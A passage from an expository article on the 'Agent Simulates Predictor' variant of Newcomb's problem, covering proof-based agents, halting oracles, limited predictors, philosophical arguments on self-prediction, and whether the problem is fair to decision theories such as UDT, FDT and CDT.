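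3. Suppose instead that Omega does not predict one-boxing. PA then proves that the large box is empty, so one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent finds no proof of a larger payoff, because it would act on that proof and make it false. In its third pass, it finds the proof that two-boxing pays $1,000, and it takes both boxes.
4. This whole argument is short in ZFC. Omega therefore finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the large box empty.

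The agent receives $1,000. Slepnev pointed out that this was very close to his own model of 2011, and LaVictoire agreed.

| | Omega searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has stronger axioms | All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent has more computing power | ZFC proofs up to length N | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

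The agent follows the same decision procedure in both rows, but it can prove that Omega's axioms are reliable only in the first row and can simulate Omega only in the second. Because LaVictoire's comparison changes both abilities at once, it does not show by itself whether the agent loses the million because it can simulate Omega or because it cannot trust Omega's axioms.

### Searching through all proofs

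LaVictoire sketches the argument without defining precisely what it means to look through all proofs in PA, of which there are infinitely many. This causes no trouble when Omega searches PA. The agent's program always finishes, so PA has a proof of what it returns, and Omega will eventually reach that proof.

An agent that searches for proofs in PA uses its first pass to look for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. If no such proof exists, an ordinary program will search forever and never start the second pass. The agent needs either a limit on proof length or some other way to find out that no proof exists.

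If the agent's proof search is limited, it checks PA proofs up to some length M, which must be large enough for the agent to reproduce Omega's search. M must also have a short description, because Omega's proof about the agent has to include it. A similar point applies to the agent that uses ZFC. LaVictoire uses N both for the number of steps a program runs and for the maximum length of the proofs it checks, but checking every proof up to length N takes exponentially more than N steps. The lemma still holds, because an expression such as 10^N takes only a few more symbols to write than N.

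The alternative is a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether a given program will ever finish. An agent can find out whether a proof exists by using the oracle on a program that searches for the proof and stops on finding it. If the oracle's output is that the program never stops, there is no proof, and the agent can move on to its next pass.

LaVictoire also wrote up a cleaner version, suggested by Jessica Taylor, in which both parties have oracles. One party has a halting oracle and uses it to find out what ZFC proves. The other reasons in a system called PA + Π1 and has a second-level oracle, which determines whether a program will finish even if that program uses a halting oracle.

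A Π1 statement is a claim that every natural number has a property that a program can check for any given number. "PA is consistent" is one example, because it means that no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA + Π1 is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. It is stronger than PA, but ZFC can prove that it is sound.

The lemma now applies to any statement built from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that such a statement is true if and only if PA + Π1 proves it. If PA + Π1 proves the statement, it is true by soundness. For the converse, suppose the statement is true. Any true Π1 statements in it are axioms of PA + Π1. Any false ones have a numerical counterexample, which PA can verify.

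The choice of an agent that consults an oracle about ZFC is a statement of this kind. It depends on whether ZFC proves certain statements, and "ZFC does not prove this" means that no number codes a proof of it. As before, an agent with ZFC and a halting oracle one-boxes when Omega has PA + Π1 and the second-level oracle, and the agent two-boxes if the two exchange systems and oracles.

This version repairs the sketch by letting each party finish a search through infinitely many proofs, and it needs no estimates of proof length. But no real computer could run either program. The version is therefore a good test of the logic in Drescher's argument, but it cannot be used to estimate how much extra computing time a real agent would need before it began to lose money.

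### Does the failing agent have reason to trust the predictor?

The PA agent can learn the prediction by running Omega's program. It cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so it has no proof that the prediction matches what it will do. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the same is true in Slepnev's model, so one could argue that two-boxing is right in both. Someone who found an empty box and had no reason to think its contents were connected with the choice would lose $1,000 by leaving the small box behind.

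The comment replies that it is still worrying that the agent's system proves that one-boxing pays $0 but not that it pays $1,000,000. Both implications are true because the agent is not going to one-box. If the agent's proofs treated the option it rejects neutrally, one would expect the system to prove both implications or neither. It proves only the one in which the box stays empty while the agent's choice varies.

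This reply shows that the agent's decision depends on which of many true implications its search happens to find, and a lack of trust in Omega cannot fully justify selecting implications that way. The reply does not establish that the agent ought to one-box.

A simple way to meet the objection would be to give the agent an axiom stating that the predictor's system is consistent, which would be enough for the agent to trust the prediction. If the predictor's system proved that the agent would make a choice it doesn't actually make, the system could also prove the actual choice by checking the agent's computation, and so would be inconsistent. But a reader of Slepnev's 2011 post observed that if each system had such an axiom about the other, both would be inconsistent.

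To see why, suppose that the predictor's system and the agent's system each prove that the other is consistent. If the predictor's system were inconsistent, the agent's system could prove this by checking the derivation of a contradiction. Since the agent's system also proves the opposite, it would be inconsistent too. The predictor's system can prove this implication, and it proves that the agent's system is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. The same argument works with the two systems exchanged.

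The unequal axioms are thus hard to avoid in a model where the predictor must prove what the agent will do. The reader thought the predictor's advantage could be called unfair, but also that the predictor could not find a proof without it. Versions that use logical inductors replace proof with high probability, which allows for trust without certainty.

### The limited predictor problem

Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post also asked whether an agent could reason about the length of its own proofs. If it could prove that any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000, it might accept a shorter proof that leads to $1,000,000. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory to do this automatically, but that the one in his model could not.

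He later found a simpler problem in which an agent can do something like it, and gave much of the credit to Wei Dai. In the *limited predictor problem*, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps. If the agent finishes within that time, the predictor fills the large box only if the agent's answer is to one-box. Otherwise, it assumes the agent will two-box and leaves the large box empty. The predictor does not reason about the agent and needs no special axioms.

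As in ASP, a program that always one-boxes wins easily. The challenge is to write a general decision-making program that reaches the same answer before time runs out.

An agent with a halting oracle can meet the challenge. It first runs a check that guards against misleading proofs about its own choice. Then it queries the oracle to find which payoff each action provably leads to, and takes the action with the higher payoff. The oracle answers each query immediately, so the agent finishes in a small number of steps, and that number can be proved. The predictor in this version can also run the agent's calls to the oracle. If the number of steps is below N, the oracle can confirm that the simulation will finish and that the prediction will be right. The agent then finds that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and takes one box.

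**Random time limit.** An ordinary program has to search for the proofs itself. Slepnev at first expected to find a program that succeeds for every N above some minimum, but he discovered an obstacle.

Suppose N is a large, algorithmically random number, which means that no program much shorter than N's digits can produce it. Most large numbers are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than long numbers. The predictor's source code must specify N, so it is at least about log N bits long. A proof about the payoff must quote the program it is about, which contains the predictor, so the proof is also longer than log N bits.

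An exhaustive search must check all shorter candidates before it reaches such a proof. There are about 2^(log N) = N candidates with log N bits, so the agent needs more than N steps to find the proof, and the predictor stops after N.

If N is a random number with 1,000 binary digits, for example, the proof is more than 1,000 bits long. N is smaller than 2^1000, the number of strings of exactly 1,000 bits. A larger N does not help, because it makes the proof longer and the search grows as fast as the time allowed.

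The argument rules out only an exhaustive search for proofs that quote the entire problem. It does not apply to a program that can simplify the problem first, for instance by noting that N is very large and ignoring its exact digits. If a person were told that the predictor would wait at least a year for an answer, they would not need to know the exact number of seconds.

An enormous limit N can have a short definition. One reader gave the example of 3^^^3. If the predictor defines N this way, its source code can be short, and so can a proof about it.

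Slepnev designed a program for this case by extending the one in *A model of UDT without proof limits*. The earlier program has no fixed limit on the length of proofs. It searches until it finds a proof of some payoff for each action, the longest of which has length L. To keep spurious proofs from affecting its choice, it then searches further, up to a much greater length f(L), such as 10^L, before it chooses the action with the better payoff.

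The extended program also takes account of how long it runs. It has a function g(L), which gives an upper limit on its running time if its first search ends with proofs of length L. Instead of looking for proofs that an action leads to a certain payoff, it looks for proofs of statements of the form

if A() = a, and A() finishes in fewer than g(L) steps, then the payoff is u.

The extra condition makes the payoff easier to prove. If the program finishes in fewer than g(L) steps, the predictor's simulation will reach the program's answer, because g(L) is below N. The prediction is then right, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The program finds these proofs, finishes in time and one-boxes.

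It succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the proof that the prediction will be right. If f(L) is 10^L, the further search checks every string up to that length, so g(L) grows roughly like 10^(10^L). N must be larger than this and still have a definition short enough to fit inside a proof of length L. Slepnev's examples of such limits use three levels of exponents or a more compact notation.

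Another reader asked whether the condition about running time was necessary, since any proof about the payoff would have to deal with the time limit anyway. Slepnev thought the reader might be right, but neither could settle it. Without the condition, the agent would have to prove how long it would run, which depends on when it finds the proofs it seeks. Even if a formal system can easily prove a statement, it may have no short proof that the agent will find that proof.

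### When the payoff depends on the computation

Slepnev's program works in a wider class of problems, where the payoff depends only on the agent's answer and running time, and giving the same answer sooner never reduces the payoff. Ordinary Newcomb's problem belongs to this class because running time makes no difference there. Dai's April 2010 variant in which the predictor's simulation has a time limit also belongs to it.

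Dai's variant is a limited predictor problem with N equal to 10^100, a number with a very short definition. Slepnev's program would still fail because its exhaustive search cannot reach proofs much longer than 100 symbols before the predictor stops. Even an alphabet of only ten symbols gives 10^100 strings of that length, and a usable proof about the boxes, the predictor and the agent's own source code would be much longer. The program shows that an agent can take its own running time into account, but only when the predictor's time limit is extremely long.

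Dai introduced his two variants in reply to Vladimir Nesov, who wanted to describe the environment as a function of the agent's strategy rather than its source code. Two programs that always give the same answers would then always receive the same payoff. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post later argued similarly that a predictor should have access only to an agent's strategy, and that ASP is badly posed because its predictor reasons about the agent's decision theory.

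Dai did not think one could describe every environment in this way. Suppose one program returns "one-box" after ten steps and another returns it after 10^150 steps. They have the same strategy, but in the variant with the time limit, the faster one receives $1,000,000 and the slower one finds the large box empty. Their payoffs differ because of how they arrived at the choice.

In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai explains how a UDT2 agent would choose how long to think. It interrupts its reasoning at regular intervals and compares what would follow from turning itself into each program it could become at that moment. One option is to think for another interval and then compare again. An agent that had already concluded that delay would lead to a worse outcome could therefore stop at once and become a program that one-boxes.

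Dai believed that UDT2 would solve ASP and both of his variants, but he did not give the details. He also wrote that he was not very happy with the theory. Before it had done much reasoning, the agent would need reliable beliefs about the effects of stopping, and he did not say where those beliefs would come from.

Dai's variant with a million boxes, where the agent needs to be hard to predict, falls outside Slepnev's class because a quick answer can be worse there. If the agent chooses quickly, Omega can run the same computation and leave the chosen box empty.

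Omega may also be able to predict the result of a long computation by using a shortcut. Suppose that the agent adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to some enormous limit, one at a time, and uses the last six digits of the total to select a box. This takes a very long time, but Omega can find the total almost immediately by multiplying the limit by the next whole number and halving the result. Because the agent can run only slightly more steps than Omega, even a shortcut that saved a tiny fraction of the work could let Omega predict the choice.

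## Does an agent that computes the prediction learn its own decision?

In LaVictoire's comparison, the agent that reasons in PA can find out what Omega predicted but cannot prove that Omega is right, so it cannot infer its own decision from the prediction. The phrase "knows the prediction" can mean that an agent knows what the predictor's program returned, that it knows the predictor is right, or that it knows its own choice.

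Running the predictor's program tells the agent only what the program returned. If the result is "two-box", the agent knows that the large box is empty. To conclude "I will two-box", it also has to know that the prediction matches its choice. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem the agent trusts the predictor but doesn't know the result, so it cannot draw the conclusion there either. It needs both pieces of knowledge. (An agent might also work out its choice by studying its own code, but then it would not be learning it from the predictor.)

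Drescher's argument for two-boxing requires only the result of the prediction. The agent holds the contents of the large box fixed and notices that the small box adds $1,000. An agent with no opinion about the predictor's accuracy would reason the same way.

An EDT agent that trusts the predictor completely becomes certain of its choice once it has computed the prediction. Probabilities conditional on the other option are then undefined, so the agent cannot compare the two options.

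An agent that trusts the predictor slightly less avoids this difficulty but faces another. Suppose the agent has computed a prediction of one-boxing and thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time. It should then be 99% sure that it will one-box. But it also knows that the large box is full, so it expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing. It therefore two-boxes. If it can foresee this reasoning, it cannot remain 99% sure that it will one-box. It can both trust the predictor and follow its own reasoning only if the prediction is two-boxing.

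An agent that one-boxes when the prediction is perfectly reliable is certain to get $1,000,000, but on the causal view it would still have done better by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects as an oversimplification some theorists' view that perfect reliability makes the choice easy because the only possible results are $1,000,000 and $1,000.

Inferring a choice is also different from making it. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) contrasts someone who predicts that they will lose a match with someone who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose, but only the second has decided to. Similarly, an agent that infers "I will two-box" from a trusted prediction still has to return an answer, and its program determines what it does with the inference.

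### Four ways to respond to a prediction

Suppose an agent runs the predictor to the end and then applies a fixed function f to the result. With two possible predictions and two possible acts, there are four possible functions. A prediction p is correct exactly when f(p) = p.

| Agent's function | If the prediction is one-boxing | If the prediction is two-boxing | Which predictions can be correct? |
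|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $0 | One-boxing |
| Always two-box | Both boxes, $1,001,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| Do as predicted | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | Either |
| Do the opposite | Both boxes, $1,001,000 | One box, $0 | Neither |

If the predictor is accurate, an agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000, even though it computes the prediction and can see that taking the small box too would add $1,000. The agent in Drescher's argument always two-boxes and gets $1,000. It could get $1,001,000 only if the predictor made a mistake.

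The agent that does as predicted would make either prediction come true, so the predictor's accuracy alone does not determine the payoff. The result depends on how the predictor chooses between the two predictions. If the agent and the predictor can both search all proofs in PA, Löb's theorem determines the result. By this theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S" for a statement S, then PA also proves S.

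Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if PA proves that this agent one-boxes. The agent one-boxes whenever the box is full, so PA proves that if PA proves the agent one-boxes, then the agent one-boxes. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box unless PA proves that the agent two-boxes. By the same argument, PA proves that the agent two-boxes, and the agent gets $1,000.

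If an agent computes the prediction and then does the opposite, no prediction about it can be correct. The agent two-boxes if the predictor expects one-boxing, and vice versa.

### Is the problem contradictory?

One objection to ASP is that it requires the predictor to be both right and wrong. We assume that the predictor foresees two-boxing when we work out what it does, but we then hold its prediction fixed while the agent considers both acts, and the prediction would be wrong about one of them.

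The story is consistent, because the agent that always two-boxes does what the predictor expected. When the agent considers taking only the empty box, it is considering something it will not do, as any agent that compares its options must. One can still argue that the agent should not hold the prediction fixed when it considers one-boxing, but this is a disagreement about how to evaluate options.

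The objection does succeed against an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives the argument in a general form. Let f be a process that predicts an agent's behaviour, and let g be a process that takes the prediction and produces different behaviour. If an agent acts on g(f), then either f was inaccurate or g did not produce different behaviour. Therefore, no predictor can be right about every agent that can compute its predictions. ASP requires only a predictor that is right about the particular agent in the story.

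### When the agent can see into the boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in the large box instead of computing it. There are again four functions, this time from what the agent sees to what it does. The predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. With an accurate predictor, the results are as follows.

| Agent's function | Large box | Choice | Payoff |
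|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Full | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Empty | One box | $0 |

Every agent now has exactly one correct prediction, even the agent in the last row, which does the opposite of what the contents suggest. It takes only the empty box, but the prediction was that it would take both boxes if that box were full, which is correct.

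The agent can also learn different things about itself. If it sees that the large box is full and trusts the predictor, it can infer that it will leave the small box. If it sees that the large box is empty, it learns only that it would have taken both boxes had the large one been full, so it can still take one box or both without making the predictor wrong.

The contradiction disappears because the predictor is answering a different question, not because the agent sees the contents. If the predictor filled a transparent box according to what the agent actually did, the payoffs would be the same as in ASP, and no prediction would be accurate for the agent that does the opposite of what is predicted. The difference between seeing and computing still matters for UDT, which is updateless only about what the agent sees.

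### Predictions that an agent can defy

Before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, philosophers and scientists had discussed agents that learn predictions of their own choices. Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, asked whether a person would have to accept such a prediction. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a "super-scientist" who can observe a person's brain and calculate what it will do next. The scientist writes down a description of the brain and shows it to the person.

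If the description is about the person's breathing, reading it may change their breathing a little. The scientist can allow for this in advance and find a description that will be correct once the person has read it. MacKay thought this was impossible if the description covered the part of the brain that would record the person's belief in it, because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date. The scientist could rely on such a description while keeping it secret, but the person would be wrong to believe it. MacKay called such a description "logically indeterminate" for that person.

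This argument works best for a complete description of a brain. A prediction that someone will take one box contains much less information, and believing it need not make it false. An agent that always one-boxes would be right to believe that it will one-box. More of MacKay's view applies to an agent that does whatever it is predicted to do. Either prediction would come true if the agent accepted it, so the agent has no reason to regard either one as inevitable before accepting it.

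Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, finds a modal fallacy in MacKay's own version of the argument. The term usually means confusing "B necessarily follows from A" with "B is necessary". Coghill thinks a version stated in terms of possible worlds avoids this mistake and supports MacKay's conclusion that the person's choice remains open.

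MacKay was concerned with what the person could believe. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that in some cases the predictor cannot even infer a correct prediction. His example is a "contrapredictive" person, who wants to falsify the prediction more than they want any particular option. This person knows all the predictor's information and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing.

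Suppose this information implies a correct prediction. The person can derive the same prediction and will do something else, which makes it false. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person can work it out.

Scriven's contrapredictive person corresponds to the agent that does the opposite of what was predicted. An agent that wants only money has no reason to behave this way in ASP. If it computes a prediction of two-boxing, defying the predictor means giving up $1,000. It would do so only if it valued proving the predictor wrong at more than $1,000.

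Another observer may still be able to predict the contrapredictive person's choice. If there are only two options and the observer knows the original prediction, the observer can predict the opposite. Scriven replied that the person might want to defy this observer too, but accepted that someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors, so someone with two options can defy only one. The choice is therefore unpredictable only for a predictor whose prediction the person can work out and wants to defy.

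In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson argued that Scriven had assumed that the predictor and the person could both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, including the person's calculation of the prediction, and the person has to repeat the predictor's calculation. So the more one calculates, the more the other may need to calculate. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that both can have enough computing power at once the "Compatibility Premise", and saw no reason to accept it.

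They granted that for any person, some predictor could do enough calculation to predict that person, and that for any predictor, some person could do enough calculation to defy it. It doesn't follow that both could finish their calculations when they face each other. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction can be correct, because the person never finds out what to defy. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

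Scriven could instead suppose that the person has no limit on how long they can calculate. Lewis and Richardson replied that the predictor could then have no limit either. If either the person or the predictor finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. The premise is therefore false only if both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

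In Slepnev's version of ASP, both sides finish because the predictor has a short proof that the agent two-boxes whatever prediction it finds. If the agent instead does the opposite of what is predicted, a predictor with sound axioms could still stop after searching a limited number of proofs, but it could not find a correct proof of its prediction. Lewis and Richardson's doubts are therefore justified for agents that defy predictions, but they do not rule out mutual prediction for other agents.

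### Can a deliberating agent assign probabilities to its options?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi questioned whether agents should predict their own choices. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. A weak version of the claim is that an agent cannot assign probability 0 or 1 to an option while it is still choosing. The strong version is that the agent should not assign any probabilities to its options.

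One argument for the strong version is about betting. Suppose an agent is about to choose a $10 prize over a $9 prize, and someone offers to pay it $5 if it takes the $9 prize. The agent accepts and takes the $9 prize, for a total of $14, even if it had been almost certain it would take the $10. Its willingness to bet shows how much it stands to gain, not how likely it thought the choice was.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says that he and Spohn claim that unconditional probabilities for one's own options are useless in deliberation. Critics sometimes describe the two as claiming that such probabilities are contradictory, but Levi says that a contradiction arises only with further assumptions. Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) derives rules like theirs from a more general principle that excludes circular dependence in choices. The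 principle resembles the restrictions that Bertrand Russell and others used to avoid logical paradoxes.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for such probabilities. Vavova summarises him as holding that the thesis conflicts with standard positions in epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. Liu and Price defend the thesis against him, arguing that it follows from how people know their own minds from the first-person point of view. They list Arif Ahmed, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz among those who find the case for it weak or clearly mistaken.

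Some models of deliberation use these probabilities directly. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) discusses a model by Brian Skyrms in which an agent begins with some probability of two-boxing, raises it when two-boxing has the higher expected value, and lowers it when one-boxing does. Suppose the agent thinks the large box is 90% likely to be full if it one-boxes and 10% likely if it two-boxes. If the agent follows EDT, it values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so it becomes more likely to one-box.

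As the agent becomes more certain of its choice, however, the choice may give it less new information about the box. Skyrms assumes that the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing move closer together and become equal when the agent is certain what it will do. One-boxing is better only while they differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1% of $1,000,000 is the $1,000 that two-boxing adds. Depending on where it starts, the agent ends up either certain to two-box or very likely, but not certain, to one-box. Huttegger replaces one of Skyrms's assumptions and gets models in which EDT agrees with CDT in more cases.

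In Skyrms's model, an agent that follows EDT loses its reason to one-box if it becomes certain of its choice. Something similar happens in ASP when the agent computes the prediction, but there the agent first becomes certain of what is in the box. Drescher's argument for two-boxing also does not require the agent to assign probabilities to its acts. Levi's thesis could therefore be a reason for an evidential agent not to infer its choice from a prediction, but it would not prevent the agent from computing what is in the box.

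### Acting against proofs about oneself

A proof-based agent can follow a rule that keeps it from proving what it will do. In the limited predictor problem, the agent with a halting oracle applies this rule before it compares payoffs. It checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev and others call this rule "playing chicken with the universe".

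If the system proved that the agent would not one-box, the agent would one-box, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore cannot prove that the agent will not one-box. It also cannot prove that the agent will two-box, because two-boxing implies not one-boxing. The same reasoning applies to the other action, so the agent cannot prove which one it will take.

The check never makes a sound agent do anything unusual, because it never finds the proof it searches for. Its purpose is to prevent spurious proofs by making the agent prove payoffs without first proving which action it will take.

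In ASP, an agent that follows the rule and reasons in a sound proof system can prove what the predictor returned or prove that the predictor is right, but not both. If the agent proved that the predictor returned "two-box" and that the prediction matched its own choice, it would prove that it two-boxes. The rule would then make it one-box, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

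A stronger system can still prove what the agent will do. If the agent reasons in PA, ZFC can prove that PA is sound and that the check will find nothing. A predictor that reasons in ZFC may then work out the agent's choice from how it compares payoffs, even though the agent cannot prove that choice in advance.

Vladimir Nesov argued that an agent can use a similar rule, which he called a diagonal step, to make itself unpredictable to others. The name refers to Georg Cantor's method for constructing a sequence that differs from every sequence on a given list. The same method shows that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

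Predictors with more limited aims can exist, but an agent that knows such a predictor's code and has enough time to run it can still compute what the predictor would conclude about the agent and do the opposite. If the predictor accepts only conclusions it can prove in a sound system, it cannot be wrong about the agent, but it will find no proof of what the agent will do.

An agent would benefit from being unpredictable in Dai's game with a million boxes, where Omega leaves the predicted box empty. But that agent doesn't have Omega's code, so it cannot run Omega and pick a different box from the one predicted. In ASP the agent has the predictor's code, but being unpredictable costs it money, because a predictor that finds no proof leaves the large box empty by default.

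An agent may cause this result without trying to. Suppose that the agent and the predictor use the same formal system, and that the agent can check much longer proofs than the predictor can. If the predictor found a proof that the agent would one-box, the agent would find it too and two-box. A consistent system therefore has no such proof short enough for the predictor to find, and the large box stays empty. For the predictor to have a chance of proving that the agent will one-box, the agent would have to check only shorter proofs than the predictor can find. But checking only shorter proofs gives the agent less protection against spurious proofs, and does not by itself give it a reason to one-box.

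## Is taking both boxes a mistake in this problem?

An agent that runs the predictor's program and sees that it predicts two-boxing knows that the large box is empty. It can take both boxes and get $1,000, or take only the large box and get nothing. Causal decision theorists think that it should obviously take both, and that failing to get the million doesn't show it made a mistake.

### The causal defence

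One argument for two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is that a friend who could see into the large box would advise taking both boxes, whatever they saw. In ASP, the agent has worked out the contents itself, so it doesn't need the friend. Anyone who thinks two-boxing is a mistake here has to appeal to something besides the two payoffs the agent is choosing between.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he defends two-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees a million does $1,000 better by taking both boxes, and so does an agent that sees an empty box. One-boxers are richer on average because they more often find a million in front of them. The same argument can be made about ASP.

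One of Schwarz's readers objected that a perfect predictor never shows a million to an agent that would take both boxes, so such an agent can't benefit from a full box. Schwarz replied that he meant a predictor that is very reliable but can err. In ASP, the objection rules out only the case where the box is full, because the agent in Drescher's argument computes a prediction of two-boxing and then does better by taking both boxes.

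Causal theorists add that the predictor rewards a disposition to one-box, which the agent can no longer acquire in time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent would want to bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction if it could. In the smoking lesion problem, it would refuse to bind itself to give up smoking, because quitting would not improve its health. They conclude that one-boxing is not irrational in the way refusing to smoke is. A causal theorist can accept this difference and still say that an agent who had no chance to bind itself before the prediction should take both boxes.

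Schwarz also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what would have happened if the two-boxer had left the small box behind. A CDT agent would say it would have got nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares find this strange when the predictor is perfect, because it describes a case in which the predictor was wrong. They think the other box would have been full. Schwarz answers that if a box is empty and nothing you do affects its contents, then in the ordinary sense of the words, you would get an empty box by taking it. He accepts another reading, in which one reasons back from the choice to the prediction that would have preceded it, and he finds this reading more natural when the predictor is highly reliable.

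Both readings make sense in ASP, so grammar alone can't determine which should guide a choice. Schwarz says that neither side in a similar disagreement about blackmail can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz does think it reasonable to ask what kind of agent an engineer should build to do well over its lifetime. An engineer who expected many problems like ASP would want an agent that predictably one-boxes. But he points out that an engineer can change what an agent wants instead of how it chooses. In the numbers game, suppose a CDT agent's pride makes accepting $1 out of $10 feel like losing $2. It would rather get nothing than write 1 against a 9. If it writes 5 instead, a human who knows this will also write 5, and the agent gets $5.

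The same trick would work in ASP if the agent disliked taking the small box by more than $1,000, though such a preference seems to have no other use. Schwarz is content to let his agent two-box, because he thinks situations like Newcomb's problem almost never arise.

### Does the predictor punish a way of computing?

No decision theory can do best in every possible problem, because someone could always pay agents for not using it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

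Their example of an unfair problem involves "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A reliable predictor rewards agents that follow this rule and punishes everyone else. They think Newcomb's predictor is different because she does not care how or why an agent one-boxes, "so long as you one-box predictably".

The last word of that sentence matters more in ASP than in the ordinary problem. As in Dai's problem with the time limit, two agents can make the same choice and receive different payoffs. An agent that one-boxes only after a computation too long for the slow predictor to follow gets nothing if the predictor leaves the box empty by default. ASP is therefore not fair by the definition. It looks fair if one compares only agents that the predictor predicts correctly, because they are all paid according to their choice.

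The definition also allows a game that Yudkowsky and Soares consider unfair. In this game, someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on the act, but the FDT agent always loses, while agents with other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to state a general rule that excludes the game.

Schwarz doubts that the definition is neutral. A causal theorist would say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the large box, which the agent does not control. On that reading, Newcomb's problem fails the test too. It passes only if "depends" is used in FDT's sense. Drescher had made much the same complaint about UDT.

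In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asked whether ASP belongs to a class of problems in which a single theory could always get the best result, not whether it was worth studying. He accepted the defence of Newcomb's problem as fair but doubted that it covered ASP, because the predictor in ASP is reliable only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough.

Wei Dai answered that he would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He thought Drescher had distilled ASP from bargaining, and gave the numbers game as the example. Leong replied that real life can be unfair. He noted that in some games, a player who becomes too rational gives the others a reason to remove them. If greater predictive power sometimes harms an agent, that may just be part of dealing with other agents.

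Dai asked why anyone would define fairness in a way that excludes ASP, since ASP did not seem impossible to solve. He suspected the definition would serve only as an excuse for not solving it. Even if no theory could do well on every problem, he thought the aim should be the best trade-off across the problems that people and their AI systems will face. Leong thought work on fair classes was useful because, in his view, one such class had led to CDT and another to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. He thought this work could continue alongside the search for practical algorithms.

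Another person who replied to Leong had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT. One consists of single-player games written as trees of moves, one of programs with a halting oracle, and one of formulas in a logic of provability. ASP fits none of them, and they had found no suitable class of ordinary programs. They agreed with Leong that ASP did not seem fair in spirit, but considered the question open.

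### Could one theory recognise every type of problem?

Leong suspected that a theory that did well on problems like ASP would have to do badly on others. Dai argued against this. Suppose one theory does well on problems like ASP and badly elsewhere, and another does the reverse. One can combine them into a theory that first works out which type of problem it faces and then uses the one that does well on that type. The combined theory would do well on both types, so a theory that solves ASP without doing worse on other problems ought to exist.

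The argument fails for the alphabet problem. A combined agent could recognise that problem and choose the alphabetically first option, but it would be following a more complicated rule that happens to agree with alphabetical decision theory here. A predictor that pays only agents with the simple rule would not pay it. No agent could be paid by both this predictor and another that pays only agents that always choose the alphabetically last option.

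If the predictor instead paid every agent it expected to choose the first option in this one problem, the combined agent would win. But a UDT agent that understood the payoffs would also win, without needing a special rule for alphabetical problems.

Dai's argument therefore assumes that an agent's payoff depends on what it does after recognising the problem, not on how it recognises it. ASP lies between the two alphabet problems in this respect. The predictor would fill the box for a combined agent as well as for a pure one-boxer, if it could work out that the combined agent would one-box. But the predictor has little computing power, so it may be unable to follow an agent that needs a long computation to recognise ASP. An agent that computes the prediction first may find that the box is empty before it has recognised the problem.

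So the combined agent has to recognise the problem early, using a method simple enough for the predictor to understand. Dai's argument makes it plausible that such an agent could exist, but does not provide the method.

Alphabetical decision theory can get the million in ASP. If the options are called "one-box" and "two-box", it takes one box, and its rule is so simple that even a slow predictor can foresee this. If someone renames the options "both boxes" and "large box only", it takes both and gets $1,000. Getting the million is therefore poor evidence that an agent reasons well unless it also does well when the details change.

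### Should a predictor see only the agent's strategy?

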